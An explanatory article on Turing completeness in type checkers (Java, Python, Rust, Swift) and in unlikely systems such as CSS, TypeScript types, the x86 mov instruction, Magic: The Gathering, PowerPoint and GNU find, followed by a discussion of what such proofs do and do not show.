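The type checkers of several popular languages are Turing complete, even though a type checker has a more limited job than a template. It decides whether each value in a program fits where the programmer has put it, and it produces only approval or an error message. Computer scientists have studied some of these type checkers one feature at a time, so we can say fairly precisely which features make them Turing complete.

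### Lists, and which way a subtype check points

Much of a type checker's work is checking whether one type is a subtype of another. Type A is a subtype of type B, written A <: B, if a program can use an A wherever it needs a B. In Java, `Integer` <: `Number`, because every integer is a number.

In Java, a list of integers is neither a subtype nor a supertype of a list of numbers. Grigore (2016) explains why in *Java Generics are Turing Complete*. If a program could treat a list of integers as a list of numbers, it could put 2.5 into it, and a program that could treat a list of numbers as a list of integers might take out 2.5 where it needed an integer.

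The danger depends on whether the program reads from the list or writes to it, so Java lets the programmer specify which. A function that only reads numbers can declare its parameter as `List<? extends Number>`, which lets it accept lists of integers. A function that only inserts integers can use `List<? super Integer>`, which lets it accept lists of integers or lists of numbers.

A `? super` list reverses the subtype order of its contents. `Integer` is a subtype of `Number`, but `List<? super Number>` is a subtype of `List<? super Integer>`, because a list that can hold any number can hold integers. A type parameter that reverses the order is contravariant, and one that keeps it, as `? extends` does, is covariant. To compare two contravariant types, the checker removes the outer layer from both and swaps the sides. Here it would then check whether `Integer` is a subtype of `Number`.

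The checker must also handle inheritance, where a programmer declares one class to be a special kind of another. If the outer layers of the two types differ, the checker replaces the left type with one it inherits from, then removes a layer as before.

### Three suspects

In 2007 Kennedy and Pierce, in *On Decidability of Nominal Subtyping with Variance*, proved that no program can settle every check of this kind. Their proof encodes Post's domino puzzle, and the type system they used has three unusual features:

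- Contravariance, as in the lists above.
- Expansively recursive inheritance, where a class inherits from a type that contains a larger version of the class itself. If `C<X>` inherits from `N<N<C<C<X>>>>`, every use of the rule can make the types longer.
- Multiple instantiation inheritance, where a class inherits from the same generic class twice with different parameters, such as `Box<Cat>` and `Box<Dog>`. The checker then has to choose between them.

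Kennedy and Pierce also proved that removing either of the first two features makes subtyping decidable. The checker can replace the type on the left with a longer one, but it only removes layers from the type on the right. Without contravariance, the two sides never swap, so the right-hand type gets shorter each time and the check has to end.

Without expansive inheritance, the types can't keep growing. Roth (2021) explains in *Study of the Subtyping Machine of Nominal Subtyping with Variance (full version)* that only finitely many types can then appear during a check, so a checker can keep a record and stop when it starts repeating itself.

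The third feature was the open question, and it mattered because Java forbids multiple instantiation inheritance but has the other two. Kennedy and Pierce conjectured that undecidability depends on all three together, which would have put Java out of reach of this kind of proof. Grigore showed that the conjecture was wrong by simulating Turing machines in Java's subtype checks. With Roth's analysis, all eight combinations now have an answer:

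| Features present | Without multiple instantiation | With multiple instantiation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the other two | decidable | decidable |
| Contravariance only | decidable | decidable |
| Expansive inheritance only | decidable | decidable |
| Both | undecidable (Grigore) | undecidable (Kennedy and Pierce) |

A decidable type system can still compute quite a lot. Roth gives a few lines of C# that recognise palindromes without contravariance. The compiler can replace the class `v0` with a pair of matching letters that have another `v0` between them, or with the middle of a palindrome. For *abba*, it checks whether `v0 E` is a subtype of `a b b a E`, where each letter is a class and `E` marks the end. It replaces `v0 E` with `a v0 a E` and removes the first `a` from both sides. It then replaces `v0 a E` with `b b a E`, which matches. For *ab*, every choice fails and the compiler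 reports an error.

### A subtype check as a tape

Grigore's proof uses classes with a single parameter, so that a type is just a string of names. `Qr<E<E<Z>>>` becomes `Qr E E Z`. All the parameters are contravariant. His warm-up example has these inheritance rules, where x stands for the rest of the string:

| Type | Inherits from |
|---|---|
| `Qr x` | `L N Qr L N x` and `E Qrl N x` |
| `Ql x` | `L N Ql L N x` and `E Qlr N x` |
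| `E x` | `Qrl N Ql E E x` and `Qlr N Qr E E x` |

The programmer makes the compiler check whether `Qr E E Z` <: `L N L N L N E E Z`. The right-hand type begins with `L`, so the compiler replaces the left-hand type with `L N Qr L N E E Z`. Both now begin with `L`. Removing it and swapping the sides gives

`N L N L N E E Z` <: `N Qr L N E E Z`

Both begin with `N`, and removing that swaps the sides back:

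`Qr L N E E Z` <: `L N L N E E Z`

This looks like the original check, except that one `L N` has moved from the right-hand type to the left-hand type. If we write the left-hand type backwards and put the right-hand type after it, the whole check looks like a tape, with `Qr` moving along it:

| Deductions | Tape |
|---|---|
| 0 | `Z E E [Qr] L N L N L N E E Z` |
| 2 | `Z E E N L [Qr] L N L N E E Z` |
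| 4 | `Z E E N L N L [Qr] L N E E Z` |
| 6 | `Z E E N L N L N L [Qr] E E Z` |
| 9 | `Z E E N L N L N L [Ql] E E Z` |
| 11 | `Z E E N L N L [Ql] L N E E Z` |
| 13 | `Z E E N L [Ql] L N L N E E Z` |
| 15 | `Z E E [Ql] L N L N L N E E Z` |
| 18 | `Z E E [Qr] L N L N L N E E Z` |

At the right-hand end, `Qr` meets an `E` and the compiler has to use the other inheritance rule. The next three deductions swap the sides three times. Because that is an odd number, the moving part ends up facing the other way, as `Ql`. It turns round again at the left-hand end, and after 18 deductions the compiler is back at the check it started with.

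To simulate a Turing machine, Grigore adds a class for each tape symbol, several classes for each state, and a marker for the position of the machine's head. The moving part can replace one symbol with several as it passes over the tape. It travels to the marker, carries out one step of the machine, continues to the end of the tape and comes back for the next step. Special symbols at the ends let the tape grow as needed. The Java program compiles if the machine halts; otherwise, type checking never ends.

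The proof does not use multiple instantiation. `E` inherits from two types, but they begin with different names, so the compiler never has to choose between them, just as a Turing machine's table gives at most one move for each state and symbol.

Grigore published a program that translates Turing machines into Java classes. His examples include counting in binary and checking whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent.

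Grigore also wanted to do something useful with the result. Programmers often chain commands together, as in `select().from().where()`, and would like the compiler to reject chains in the wrong order. He proved that Java's type checker can enforce any context-free grammar, a kind of rule set that covers most of the syntax of programming languages, in polynomial time. Unfortunately, the polynomial's degree is very high. The parser he started with takes O(n³) steps, so its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of commands. A Turing machine has to move back and forth along its tape to find each variable, which raises this to about n⁶. The subtype check then sweeps the entire tape for every step of the Turing machine, which raises the total to about n⁹.

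For one small grammar, the translation produced more than a gibibyte of Java, too much for the compiler to handle in reasonable time. When Grigore designed the Turing machine by hand, the code shrank to a few mebibytes, and the compiler could check strings of up to ten letters in minutes.

The practical consequences for Java are modest so far. Nobody can write a Java type checker that is always correct and always finishes. Grigore was more worried that a future version of Java might perform these subtype checks while a program runs, because a malicious user might then make the program hang.

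### Python's type hints

Python didn't originally have a type checker. Programmers can now add type hints, which Python itself does not check, and run a separate tool such as Mypy to look for mistakes. Roth (2022), in *Python Type Hints are Turing Complete*, noticed that the rules for these hints allow contravariance and place no apparent restriction on expansive inheritance. Two class definitions, adapted from Kennedy and Pierce, are enough to cause trouble:

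```
class N(Generic[Z]): ...                     # Z is contravariant
class C(Generic[X], N[N["C[C[X]]"]]): ...

_: N[C[Any]] = C[Any]()
```

The last line makes Mypy check whether `C[Any]` <: `N[C[Any]]`. `C[Any]` inherits from `N[N[C[C[Any]]]]`, so Mypy can remove an `N` from each side and swap them. With A for `Any` and the brackets left out, the check develops like this:

| Deductions | Left | Right |
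|---|---|---|
| 0 | `C A` | `N C A` |
| 1 | `C A` | `N C C A` |
| 2 | `C C A` | `N C C A` |
| 3 | `C C A` | `N C C C A` |
| 4 | `C C C A` | `N C C C A` |

Every two deductions add a `C` to both sides, so no check ever repeats, and keeping a record of earlier ones wouldn't help. In practice, Mypy crashes with a segmentation fault instead of running forever, probably because each deduction is a function call nested inside the previous one and the stack runs out of memory.

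The same two features that let a check run forever are enough for Grigore's construction, which simulates a Turing machine. Roth got it to run in Mypy and then designed a faster encoding. In Grigore's version, the moving part can turn only at the ends of the tape, because only the end marker `E` inherits from the classes that reverse it. In Roth's version, `N`, the padding between symbols, can reverse the moving part, so it can turn next to any cell. The moving part also marks the position of the Turing machine's head, so it doesn't have to travel along the tape to find a marker. Each step of the Turing machine therefore takes at most eight deductions, however long the tape is.

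Roth compared the two encodings on a Turing machine that recognises palindromes in O(n²) steps. In theory, Grigore's encoding needs O(n³) deductions for this and Roth's needs O(n²). Mypy crashes when it runs out of call stack memory, so Roth searched for the smallest stack that avoided a crash in each check. His encoding needed far less memory. Stack size measures the depth of nested calls, not running time, but it is a reasonable proxy for the number of deductions.

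### Banning the dangerous pattern

Since undecidability requires both features, a language designer can restore decidability by giving up one of them. Contravariance is useful in ordinary code, so designers have restricted expansive inheritance instead. According to Roth, the Scala specification and the standard for Microsoft's .NET platform both do this. The restriction is a check on the inheritance rules themselves, and Grigore says that, roughly, the check passes only if the simulated tape can't grow without limit.

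He concluded that his proof doesn't apply to Scala or C#, but this is less clear for C#. Roth later published C# declarations that combine contravariance with expansive inheritance, and reports that they compile. Apparently the C# compiler accepts at least some classes that the .NET restriction is meant to exclude.

In *Undecidability of D&lt;: and Its Decidable Fragments*, Hu and Lhoták (2018) proved that type checking is also undecidable in a small part of the theory behind Scala 3. They trace the difficulty mainly to a rule for comparing functions whose parameters have different types. Restricting this rule, and dropping another that can make unrelated types count as subtypes of each other, restores decidability. Scala's compiler already leaves out the second rule.

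Hu and Lhoták also found a gap in an earlier attempt at the proof. That attempt translated a known undecidable system into the Scala theory and showed that every "yes" answer stayed "yes", but it didn't show the same for "no" answers, and one of them in fact became "yes". Preserving the "yes" answers isn't enough to prove undecidability. Hu and Lhoták illustrate this with a system in which every type is a subtype of every other. Translating into that system preserves every "yes", yet the system is trivially decidable.

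Banning expansive inheritance in Python would make some currently valid programs invalid. Roth adds that a ban might not be enough, since nobody has examined all the other features of type hints. The issue tracker for OpenJDK, the main version of Java, has an entry titled *Develop a strategy for coping with expansive inheritance*, which lists a ban as one option. It describes such declarations as uncommon and "perhaps completely useless".

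That is probably right about everyday code, and it helps explain why undecidable type checkers cause so few complaints. But when a programmer does run into the problem, the compiler times out with little indication of what to change, as Zhu, Robinson and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantically Separating Nominal Wyvern for Usability and Decidability*. They designed the type system of a research language, Nominal Wyvern, to keep subtyping decidable without making the language much harder to use.

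### Rust and Swift

Associated types, like subtyping, can make a type checker Turing complete. In Rust and Swift, a programmer can attach one type to another and have the compiler look it up. These lookups can be recursive and the types can nest without limit, as with named types in C++ templates.

*Rust's Type System is Turing-Complete* began as a reply to a Reddit complaint that everyone said this about Rust but nobody had a proof. It presents an interpreter for Smallfuck, a language with five instructions that move along a row of bits, flip the current bit and repeat a block while the current bit is 1. Both the program and the row of bits are Rust types, and the row is stored like Veldhuizen's tape in C++, with a list on each side of the current bit. An ordinary interpreter, written for the same language, was used to check that the results agreed.

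A more recent project, *Virtual machine in Rust type system*, simulates a small processor with two 8-bit registers and a stack. Its author says the main obstacles to a more realistic machine are a lack of patience and the compiler's recursion limit. One reply mentioned that someone had already run the game Doom in TypeScript's types.

*Termination checking for type substitution*, by the compiler engineer Slava Pestov, uses Swift types to encode the tag system for the 3x + 1 problem described earlier, with the letters a, b and c. Each letter is a type that contains the rest of the string. The type for a has an attached type called `Next`, defined as `T.Pop.B.C.Next`, where `T` is the string without its first letter. `Pop` removes the second letter, `B` and `C` add b and c at the end, and the final `Next` repeats the process on the new string. Writing `End.A.A.A.Next` makes the compiler run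 the tag system on aaa until it stops.

The same method works for any tag system, including a universal one, although that needs 578 types, according to Pestov's follow-up, *Two more undecidable problems in the Swift type system*. Such constructions are easy to get wrong. The follow-up's first example didn't compile because one of its three rules added the wrong letter. A reader found the mistake, and the corrected version compiled.

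Pestov had found a different problem three years earlier. *Swift type checking is undecidable* shows that a programmer can write a set of equations between types for which no program can always tell whether two types are equal. As he later pointed out in *BrainF\*\*\* in the Swift type system*, this doesn't quite make Swift's type checking Turing complete, because the equations encode an undecidable question rather than a running computation. He rewrote that part of the compiler to reject any set of equations it can't fully solve, including some that are decidable.

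Pestov left the tag system alone. The old compiler was supposed to answer questions that no general method can solve, whereas here it only follows well-defined steps that may never end. Guaranteeing that they end would also mean rejecting valid programs. Programmers do sometimes write an endless definition by mistake, which makes the compiler hang or crash, so he suggested limiting the number of steps or checking for the most obvious loops.

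All four of his constructions depend on an addition to Swift that lets a protocol require its associated types to conform to that same protocol. He wondered whether Swift has undiscovered ways to encode a Turing machine without this feature.

### A parser that became universal during a tidy-up

*I accidentally wrote a Turing-complete parsing library* describes how the developer of lexy, a C++ library for building parsers, found in 2021 that he had made it Turing complete without noticing. Users of lexy write a grammar as a set of rules, called productions, which can refer to themselves or each other.

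Ordinary grammars of this kind can't check that the closing tag in a web page matches the opening one, because they can't remember the tag's name. Context variables, which a grammar can change as it reads, were added to solve this. One kind is a counter that a rule can increase, decrease and compare with zero. At first, each variable belonged to a single production, and the productions called by that one couldn't see it. A later reorganisation of the code moved the variables' storage to a central place. Every production could then use the counters of the production that had called it, so a grammar could combine counters with recursion.

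To demonstrate the result, he wrote a grammar for a small language called WHILE, which has variables, addition and subtraction of constants, "if" statements and loops. Parsing a WHILE program with this grammar also runs it. When the parser reads `a += |||;`, it adds one to the counter for `a` for each stroke. At an "if", it tests a counter and then either reads the block that follows or skips to the closing bracket. To repeat a loop's block, it goes back to the start of the loop and reads the same text again. His examples compute Fibonacci numbers and test for primes.

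Lexy had no rule for going back to reread the text while keeping the counters, so the author wrote one. The interpreter therefore isn't quite a program for the library as it stood, but lexy's Turing completeness doesn't really depend on that rule. A grammar can have one production for each state of a simple counting machine, and each production can test a counter, change it and call the next production. Such a machine is universal with only two counters if they can grow without limit. Lexy's counters are ordinary C++ integers, which have a maximum size, so the result relies on the usual idealisation that they don't.

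The reorganisation may not have been the decisive step. Lexy's rules can also loop within a single production, and the author's code uses such a loop to reset a counter to zero. If those loops and tests were available before the change, someone could have written a counting program as one very long rule.

The author decided to keep the new code because it was cleaner and simpler, and restoring the old limit would have taken extra work. He pointed out that lexy had always allowed infinite loops, and that anyone worried about a grammar can search it for context variables. Building his WHILE interpreter took 15 seconds on his laptop, mostly because the compiler had to instantiate so many C++ templates.

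## Working computers built from style sheets, slides, games and single instructions

Programmers have also built complete computers in software and games not designed for programming, and have run many of them. Style sheets and slides can store data and make choices, but a person often has to keep pressing a key or clicking to move them to the next step.

### Style sheets with a person as the clock

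CSS, the language of web style sheets, consists of rules that apply a style wherever a condition is met. For example, a rule can colour any box that comes straight after a ticked checkbox. The style of a box can therefore depend on its neighbours, which is most of what Rule 110 requires. In early 2011 the programmer Eli Fox-Epstein showed Rule 110 running in CSS and HTML, the language that describes what a web page contains.

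In the HTML5 and CSS3 implementation of Rule 110, the cells were elements of the page. CSS could work out which boxes should come next, but it can't tick a checkbox, so the user had to. The user did this by pressing Tab and Space in turn, according to someone who asked online *how does this implementation of turing complete rule 110 in html5 css3 work*. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* instead describes mouse clicks as driving the computation.

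The demonstration spread to Wikipedia and professors' websites, but it didn't prove what people thought it did. Eli and Jonas, in *CSS3 proven to be turing complete*, explain that the original was not Turing complete and offer a modified version. In the code collection *Stupid Machines*, efoxepstein labels the first version "not a valid proof". A post by 11011110 (2026) calls such attempts unsatisfactory because the pages had a fixed number of cells instead of the endless row that Rule 110's proof assumes, and because the user had to do something at every step. A commenter on rebane2001's *Show HN* post recalled that some CSS machines made the user tick thousands of boxes.

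In *CSS is Turing complete*, the programmer mooninaut objected that even pencil and paper would count as Turing complete with a person's help. The same project contains CSS programs that, once started, keep running on their own until the browser runs out of capacity.

### A clock that needs only a mouse pointer

A CSS variable can't depend on itself. If a style sheet sets `count` to `input` + 1 and `input` to `count`, the browser rejects the circular definition as an error. Ori (2023) published a way round this in *Expert CSS* that September.

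The trick relies on animations. An animation can copy one variable into another, and while the animation is paused, the browser keeps the copied value even if the original changes. Ori uses two animations. One, `capture`, copies the count into a holding variable, and the other, `hoist`, copies the held value back into the input. If the two never run at the same moment, the browser never encounters a circle. The first cycle goes like this:

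| Phase | `capture` | `hoist` | Held value | Input | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | running | paused | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | paused | paused | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paused | running | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | paused | paused | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When phase 0 repeats, `capture` reads the 2. Phases 1 and 3 are needed because the browser recalculates an animation whenever it starts or pauses, so without them both animations would run together for one frame.

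Four page elements, stacked on top of each other, drive the phases. When the mouse pointer is over one element, the next expands to cover it, so the pointer is now over that one. The user only has to leave the pointer on the page. Each phase lasts one repaint, so a screen that refreshes 60 times a second allows at most 15 full cycles a second.

That was fast enough for Conway's Game of Life on a 42-by-42 grid and for a playable version of the arcade game Breakout. At the time it worked only in Chrome. Ori also found that the counter stopped working at 100 unless the style sheet declared it to be an integer, because the browser otherwise stored it as a nested sum that grew one level deeper each time.

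### An x86 processor in CSS

Lyra Rebane's *x86CSS*, released in February 2026, runs ordinary compiled programs. A programmer writes a program in C and compiles it with GCC into machine code for the 8086, the 16-bit ancestor of the processors in most PCs. A Python script puts that code into a style sheet, and the browser executes it one instruction at a time.

The clock no longer needs a pointer and instead combines an animation with container style queries, which apply a style only if a variable has a certain value. Conffab's *Putting the C in CSS Crimes*, a summary of a talk by Rebane, explains that these queries control the animations that pass values around a triangle of variables. A small script on the page provides a faster, steadier clock, but the program still runs with scripts turned off. The style sheet can make choices with `if()` statements, a recent addition to CSS.

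The machine has 1,536 bytes of memory by default, and the programmer can add more only when building the page. The bundled programs calculate Fibonacci numbers, print Pascal's triangle and play a variation of the word game Wordle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprising developer somehow writes an x86 CPU emulator in plain CSS*.

Rebane wrote and compiled the programs first, then added each instruction they used, so parts of the processor are missing or wrong. For example, it doesn't set the carry and overflow flags, which record that the result of a calculation didn't fit. Tom's Hardware adds that it can't handle interrupts or input and output through ports, and that it can't run Doom, the 1993 shooting game that programmers like to run on unlikely devices. Doom needs a 32-bit processor and 4 MB of memory, about 2,700 times this processor's default.

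The page works only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome, because other browsers don't yet support all the features it uses. Rebane gives no figure for the page's speed, but says programs written directly in CSS would run much faster than programs on an emulated 8086.

### Doom in TypeScript's types

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with types, and a type can be an exact piece of text, so a variable of type `"red"` can hold only the word "red". TypeScript can also compute one such type from another, for example by turning `"red"` into `"RED"`. In 2025, the engineer Dimitri Mitropoulos used this to build a machine that runs in the type checker and produced a frame of Doom.

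He told Software Engineering Daily that the whole engine depends on three operations: adding a character to a string, removing one, and going through a string and changing its characters. Numbers are strings of 0s and 1s. To add 0001 and 0001, a type first reverses both strings to start with the units. It looks up the pair 1 and 1 in a small table, which gives 0 with 1 to carry. It then applies itself to the remaining digits, where 0 and 0 with the carry give 1. Finally, it reverses the result, 0100, to get 0010, which is 2 in binary. Subtraction reuses this code by adding a negative number.

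Mitropoulos used these pieces to build the 116 instructions that Doom needs from WebAssembly, a simple machine language that browsers can run. Strings serve as memory, and lookup tables implement choices. The type checker moves the program from one step to the next because it can't finish checking a recursive type until it has expanded every level. The result is a long string that contains the picture on the screen.

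Willison (2025), in *TypeScript types can run DOOM*, reports that the type definitions came to 3.5 trillion lines, or 177 terabytes, and that the first frame took 12 days at 20 million type instantiations a second. That makes about 21 trillion instantiations for one frame. The run also needed 90 gigabytes of working memory. Mitropoulos worked almost constantly for a year and wrote three versions of the engine, testing every operation heavily, partly with random inputs.

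Mitropoulos had set out to show that TypeScript's types couldn't run Doom, and to find the obstacle that would stop it. Programmers already knew that the types were Turing complete, but he thought this was almost no guide to what they could do in practice. He didn't believe it would work until the picture appeared. He now suggests, half seriously, asking whether a system is "Doom complete", meaning that it can produce one frame of Doom within a human lifetime.

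### A processor with one instruction

The x86 processors in most PCs have hundreds of instructions. One of them, `mov`, only copies a value, for example from memory into a register, a small storage slot in the processor. In *mov is Turing-complete* (2013), the Cambridge computer scientist Stephen Dolan proved that `mov` and a single jump back to the start of the program are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Dolan considers it cheating to use `mov` to write other instructions into memory for the processor to run, so his proof doesn't use that method.

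It isn't obvious how a copying instruction can compare two things. Dolan's solution is to treat the things as memory addresses. Suppose registers A and B each contain an address, and the program needs to know whether the addresses are the same:

| Instruction | A and B are both 100 | A is 100, B is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Store 0 at address A | 100 holds 0 | 100 holds 0 |
| Store 1 at address B | 100 holds 1 | 100 holds 0, 200 holds 1 |
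| Read address A | result 1 | result 0 |

If the addresses are the same, the 1 overwrites the 0. Otherwise, the 1 is written elsewhere and the 0 remains. The program can then use the result to choose between two values by storing them in neighbouring places in memory and reading the first if the result is 0 or the second if it is 1.

Each tape symbol has its own address, so this comparison can test whether the symbol under the machine's head matches a rule. The tape is two lists, one on each side of the head, as in Veldhuizen's C++ templates. The program can't skip instructions, so it runs all of them even when the rule doesn't match. In that case it writes the old symbol back and moves the head away and back, leaving everything as it was. Each pass tests one rule in 62 `mov` instructions, and the jump then starts the next pass. To halt, the program crashes itself by reading from address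 0, which is invalid.

Dolan's method is sound, but the printed program contains two slips. The two entries in the table that controls halting are swapped, so the program crashes when it should continue, and vice versa. The program also wrongly overwrites the left-hand list with the right-hand one when it takes the next cell from the right-hand list. Swapping the two entries back and changing one register from R to L fixes both slips.

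Hackaday's *One Instruction to Rule Them All* (2021) describes a C compiler that translates programs entirely into `mov` instructions, using the same three-step comparison. Where an operation should have no effect, the program directs it to a dummy address. People have played Doom compiled this way, according to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*.

### A card game in which nobody has a choice

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) designed a position in the trading card game Magic: The Gathering that runs a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols. Once the position is set up, neither player has any decisions left to make.

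Every creature has a power and a toughness, written as 3/3, for example, and dies if its toughness falls to 0. The tape is a collection of creatures, and each creature's type stands for a symbol. An Aetherborn is symbol 1, for instance, and a Sliver is symbol 18. Creatures to the left of the machine's head are green, and those to the right are white. A creature's power and toughness show how far it is from the head. The creature under the head is 2/2, its neighbours are 3/3, and so on.

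Each rule of the Turing machine is a card whose text other cards have altered. The card Rotlung Reanimator normally creates a Zombie when a Cleric dies. One altered copy instead creates a white 2/2 Sliver when an Aetherborn dies, which represents the rule "if you read symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". The machine has two states and 18 symbols, so it needs 36 such cards, one for each combination. Some are copies of a similar card, Xathrid Necromancer, which also makes the machine change state.

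One step uses three spells. Infest takes 2 from every creature's toughness for one turn, which kills only the creature under the head, and a Reanimator replaces it. Cleansing Beam, together with other cards on the table, adds 2 to the numbers of every creature with the new creature's colour. Soul Snuffers then takes 1 from every creature. This is how a short piece of tape changes when the head reads an Aetherborn:

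| Creature | Start | After Infest | After Cleansing Beam | After Soul Snuffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Basilisk | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| Green Elf | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| Aetherborn | 2/2 | dies; white Sliver 2/2 | Sliver 4/4 | Sliver 3/3 |
| White Demon | 3/3 | 3/3 | 5/5 | 4/4 |

The Elf is now 2/2, so the head has moved one place to the left. If the head reaches the end of the tape, further cards add a blank cell.

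A card called Wild Evocation keeps the machine going by forcing the first player to cast the only card in her hand at the start of each turn. The spell then goes to the bottom of her deck to be used again. Each step takes four turns for each player, or three if the machine changes state. The first player wins if the machine halts, and the game is a draw if it runs forever. So no program can always predict the result of a game of Magic, even when every remaining move is forced.

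Churchill's earlier version needed four players and relied on cards with effects that a player "may" use, so anyone could stop the computation by declining. The new one uses a tournament-legal 60-card deck and, with a lucky draw, can be set up on the first turn. Churchill and colleagues give the deck and the position but don't report playing out a computation. They warn that players might run out of table space or break the tournament rules on slow play. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) has since extended this kind of proof to another trading card game.

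In the Civilization strategy games, by contrast, the player does some of the machine's work. In *Turing Completeness and Sid Meier's Civilization*, de Wynter (2021) stores the tape as roads on the map. In one of the three games he covers, the state is the amount of Culture that a player's land produces, and he ran a three-state program in that game. But the player, or a script, has to look up each move in a table outside the game and then give the orders. The construction also assumes an endless map and unlimited turns.

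### PowerPoint

In PowerPoint, clicking a particular shape can start an animation that makes other shapes appear, disappear or move. The shapes on the slide can therefore store data, and the shape that is available to click determines what happens next. Tom Wildenhain, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a Turing machine this way and presented it in 2017 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research. He told Digital Trends that he had made PowerPoint games since grade school, and when he learned about Turing machines at university, he thought PowerPoint could probably be one.

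A Turing machine built in PowerPoint uses only animations, without any of the program's scripting features. The user enters a program on a punch card drawn on the slide, then keeps clicking the one shape that responds. Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017) calls the machine universal but very slow. Building it took 1,600 animations and 700 shapes, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024).

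Despite all those parts, the tape has only eight bits, according to *PPSuite* (2019), a student project that set out to run C programs in PowerPoint. Later builders generated their slides with code. *PowerPointGenerator* produced a Rule 110 machine with about 1,200 shapes and 6,100 animations, and an interpreter for the tiny programming language Brainfuck with about 2,500 shapes and 15,000 animations. The user runs them by clicking repeatedly on one fixed spot.

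### Directories that search themselves

`find`, a standard command on Linux, looks through directories and can run another command on each one it visits. If that command is `mkdir`, which makes a directory, `find` goes on to visit the new directory as well. These two lines therefore never finish:

```
mkdir x
find x -execdir mkdir {}/x ;
```

The first attempt to turn `find` into a computer ran Rule 110 on a row whose width the user had to fix in advance, and *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* still lists it with that limit. Oka (2026), in *Turing Completeness of GNU find*, removes the limit by using a tag system. Each letter is a directory inside the previous one, so a long path spells out one string after another. `find` checks the path against patterns to determine which letters to add, then visits the directory it has just made and repeats.

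One of Oka's test cases starts with baa and uses the rules a → ccbaH, b → cca and c → cc. It deletes two letters per step and stops when H comes first:

baa → acca → caccbaH → ccbaHcc → baHcccc → Hcccccca

Nothing erases the old strings, so five steps leave a path 43 directories deep. A real computer eventually runs out of disk space, reaches its maximum path length or can't hold more directories. The construction also depends on the GNU version of `find`, because the general standard for such commands doesn't specify whether `find` visits directories created during the search. `mkdir` is no longer essential. Since 2022, GNU `find` has been able to read its starting points from a file, and Oka keeps it running by making it add to that file as it reads.

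### What a run adds to a proof

Running a machine is a strict test of its encoding. A reader can follow and accept Dolan's argument and still miss both slips, but a processor would crash at the end of the first pass. A run can also help show where the computing happens. The Wordle game in x86CSS has to respond to letters the player types after the style sheet is complete, so Rebane can't simply have written the answers into it.

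A run also shows how much time and memory a computation takes, which a proof of universality does not. Nobody could have worked out from the Turing completeness of TypeScript's types whether a frame of Doom would take a second or a million years. It took 12 days with Mitropoulos's construction, but a better encoding might be much faster, just as Roth's encoding for Python's type hints needed far less memory than Grigore's. A successful run therefore gives only an upper limit on the time and memory a task needs.

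No run can show that a machine works for every program, since each run uses a finite amount of memory and time. The claim that it does still depends on an argument that its memory could grow as needed. In Magic and `find`, the construction adds cells or directories during the computation. An x86CSS page has only the memory its programmer gave it, and a program that needs more will fail until someone builds a bigger page.

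## What a proof of Turing completeness shows and what it leaves open

Proofs of Turing completeness assume unlimited memory, usually ignore running time, and rely on someone's choice of encoding. Critics have objected to all three, and some philosophers have argued that with enough freedom in the encoding, even a rock computes everything.

### Finite memory

Clement Cherlin's Turing machine in CSS only needs the user to move the mouse to a starting position within five seconds of opening the page. In March 2026 the computer scientist David Eppstein, who posts as 11011110, preferred it to the older Rule 110 pages but noticed that its tape still seems to have a fixed length, because each cell is an element of the page. A machine with a fixed-length tape has finitely many configurations, so a program can always decide whether it will halt.

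Karper's formula counts a machine's configurations by multiplying states, cells and possible tapes. A machine with four states, eight cells and two symbols has 4 × 8 × 2⁸ = 8,192 configurations. If it is still running after 8,192 steps, it will never stop, so a checker only has to count steps to tell whether it halts.

Every computer anyone has built also has finite memory. Engineers can extend it, but not indefinitely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes. If a fixed tape disqualifies the CSS page from being Turing complete, it disqualifies laptops too, but in practice people don't use the term so strictly. For example, Serra-Garcia's *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design* (2019) applies it to an 8-bit processor made of simulated springs and masses. In an online discussion of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*,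 one commenter explained that people call a system Turing complete if it would be universal when expanded without limit.

Counting steps is also infeasible for all but the smallest machines. x86CSS has 1,536 bytes of memory, or 12,288 bits, so its memory alone can have 2¹²²⁸⁸ different contents, a number with 3,700 digits. Even at a billion steps a second, counting that many steps would take a number of seconds with 3,691 digits.

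A fixed limit matters more if it is part of the system's definition. Eppstein notes that Cherlin's machine can still do any computation if the programmer knows in advance how much tape it needs, since the programmer can make the page long enough. A JPEG XL programmer can't add space in this way if the format confines the computation to squares of 1,024 pixels.

Eppstein adds that a fixed length is a bigger problem for Rule 110 than for a Turing machine. A Turing machine can run for a very long time on a short tape. In the proof for Rule 110, clock signals keep arriving from the left and copies of the program from the right. A finite row eventually runs out of both, so a longer computation needs a longer row even if the simulated machine uses little tape.

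### How slow a universal system can be

The exponential slowdown in Cook's first proof came from Cocke and Minsky's 1964 translation of Turing machines into tag systems, not from Rule 110 itself. A tag system processes its string from front to back and carries almost no information from one letter to the next, so it cannot easily detect which letters are neighbours. Cook calls this the "geometry problem".

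Cocke and Minsky solved this by making the order of the letters irrelevant. They treated the tape's contents as one large number and wrote that number as a row of identical letters. The tag system can read off a digit by dividing, much as the 3x + 1 system distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. But in the version Cook presents, simulating a two-symbol machine with ten squares of data to the left of its head takes more than 4¹¹, or about four million, copies of one letter. Each further square makes the row roughly four times longer, and the tag system must work through the whole row repeatedly.

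The problem was not solved until 2006. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, describe how a tag system can find a symbol by its position relative to the others, without the long rows. Their tag system takes on the order of t⁴(log t)² steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. For Rule 110, *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives a bound of t³ log t and mentions an improvement to t² log t.

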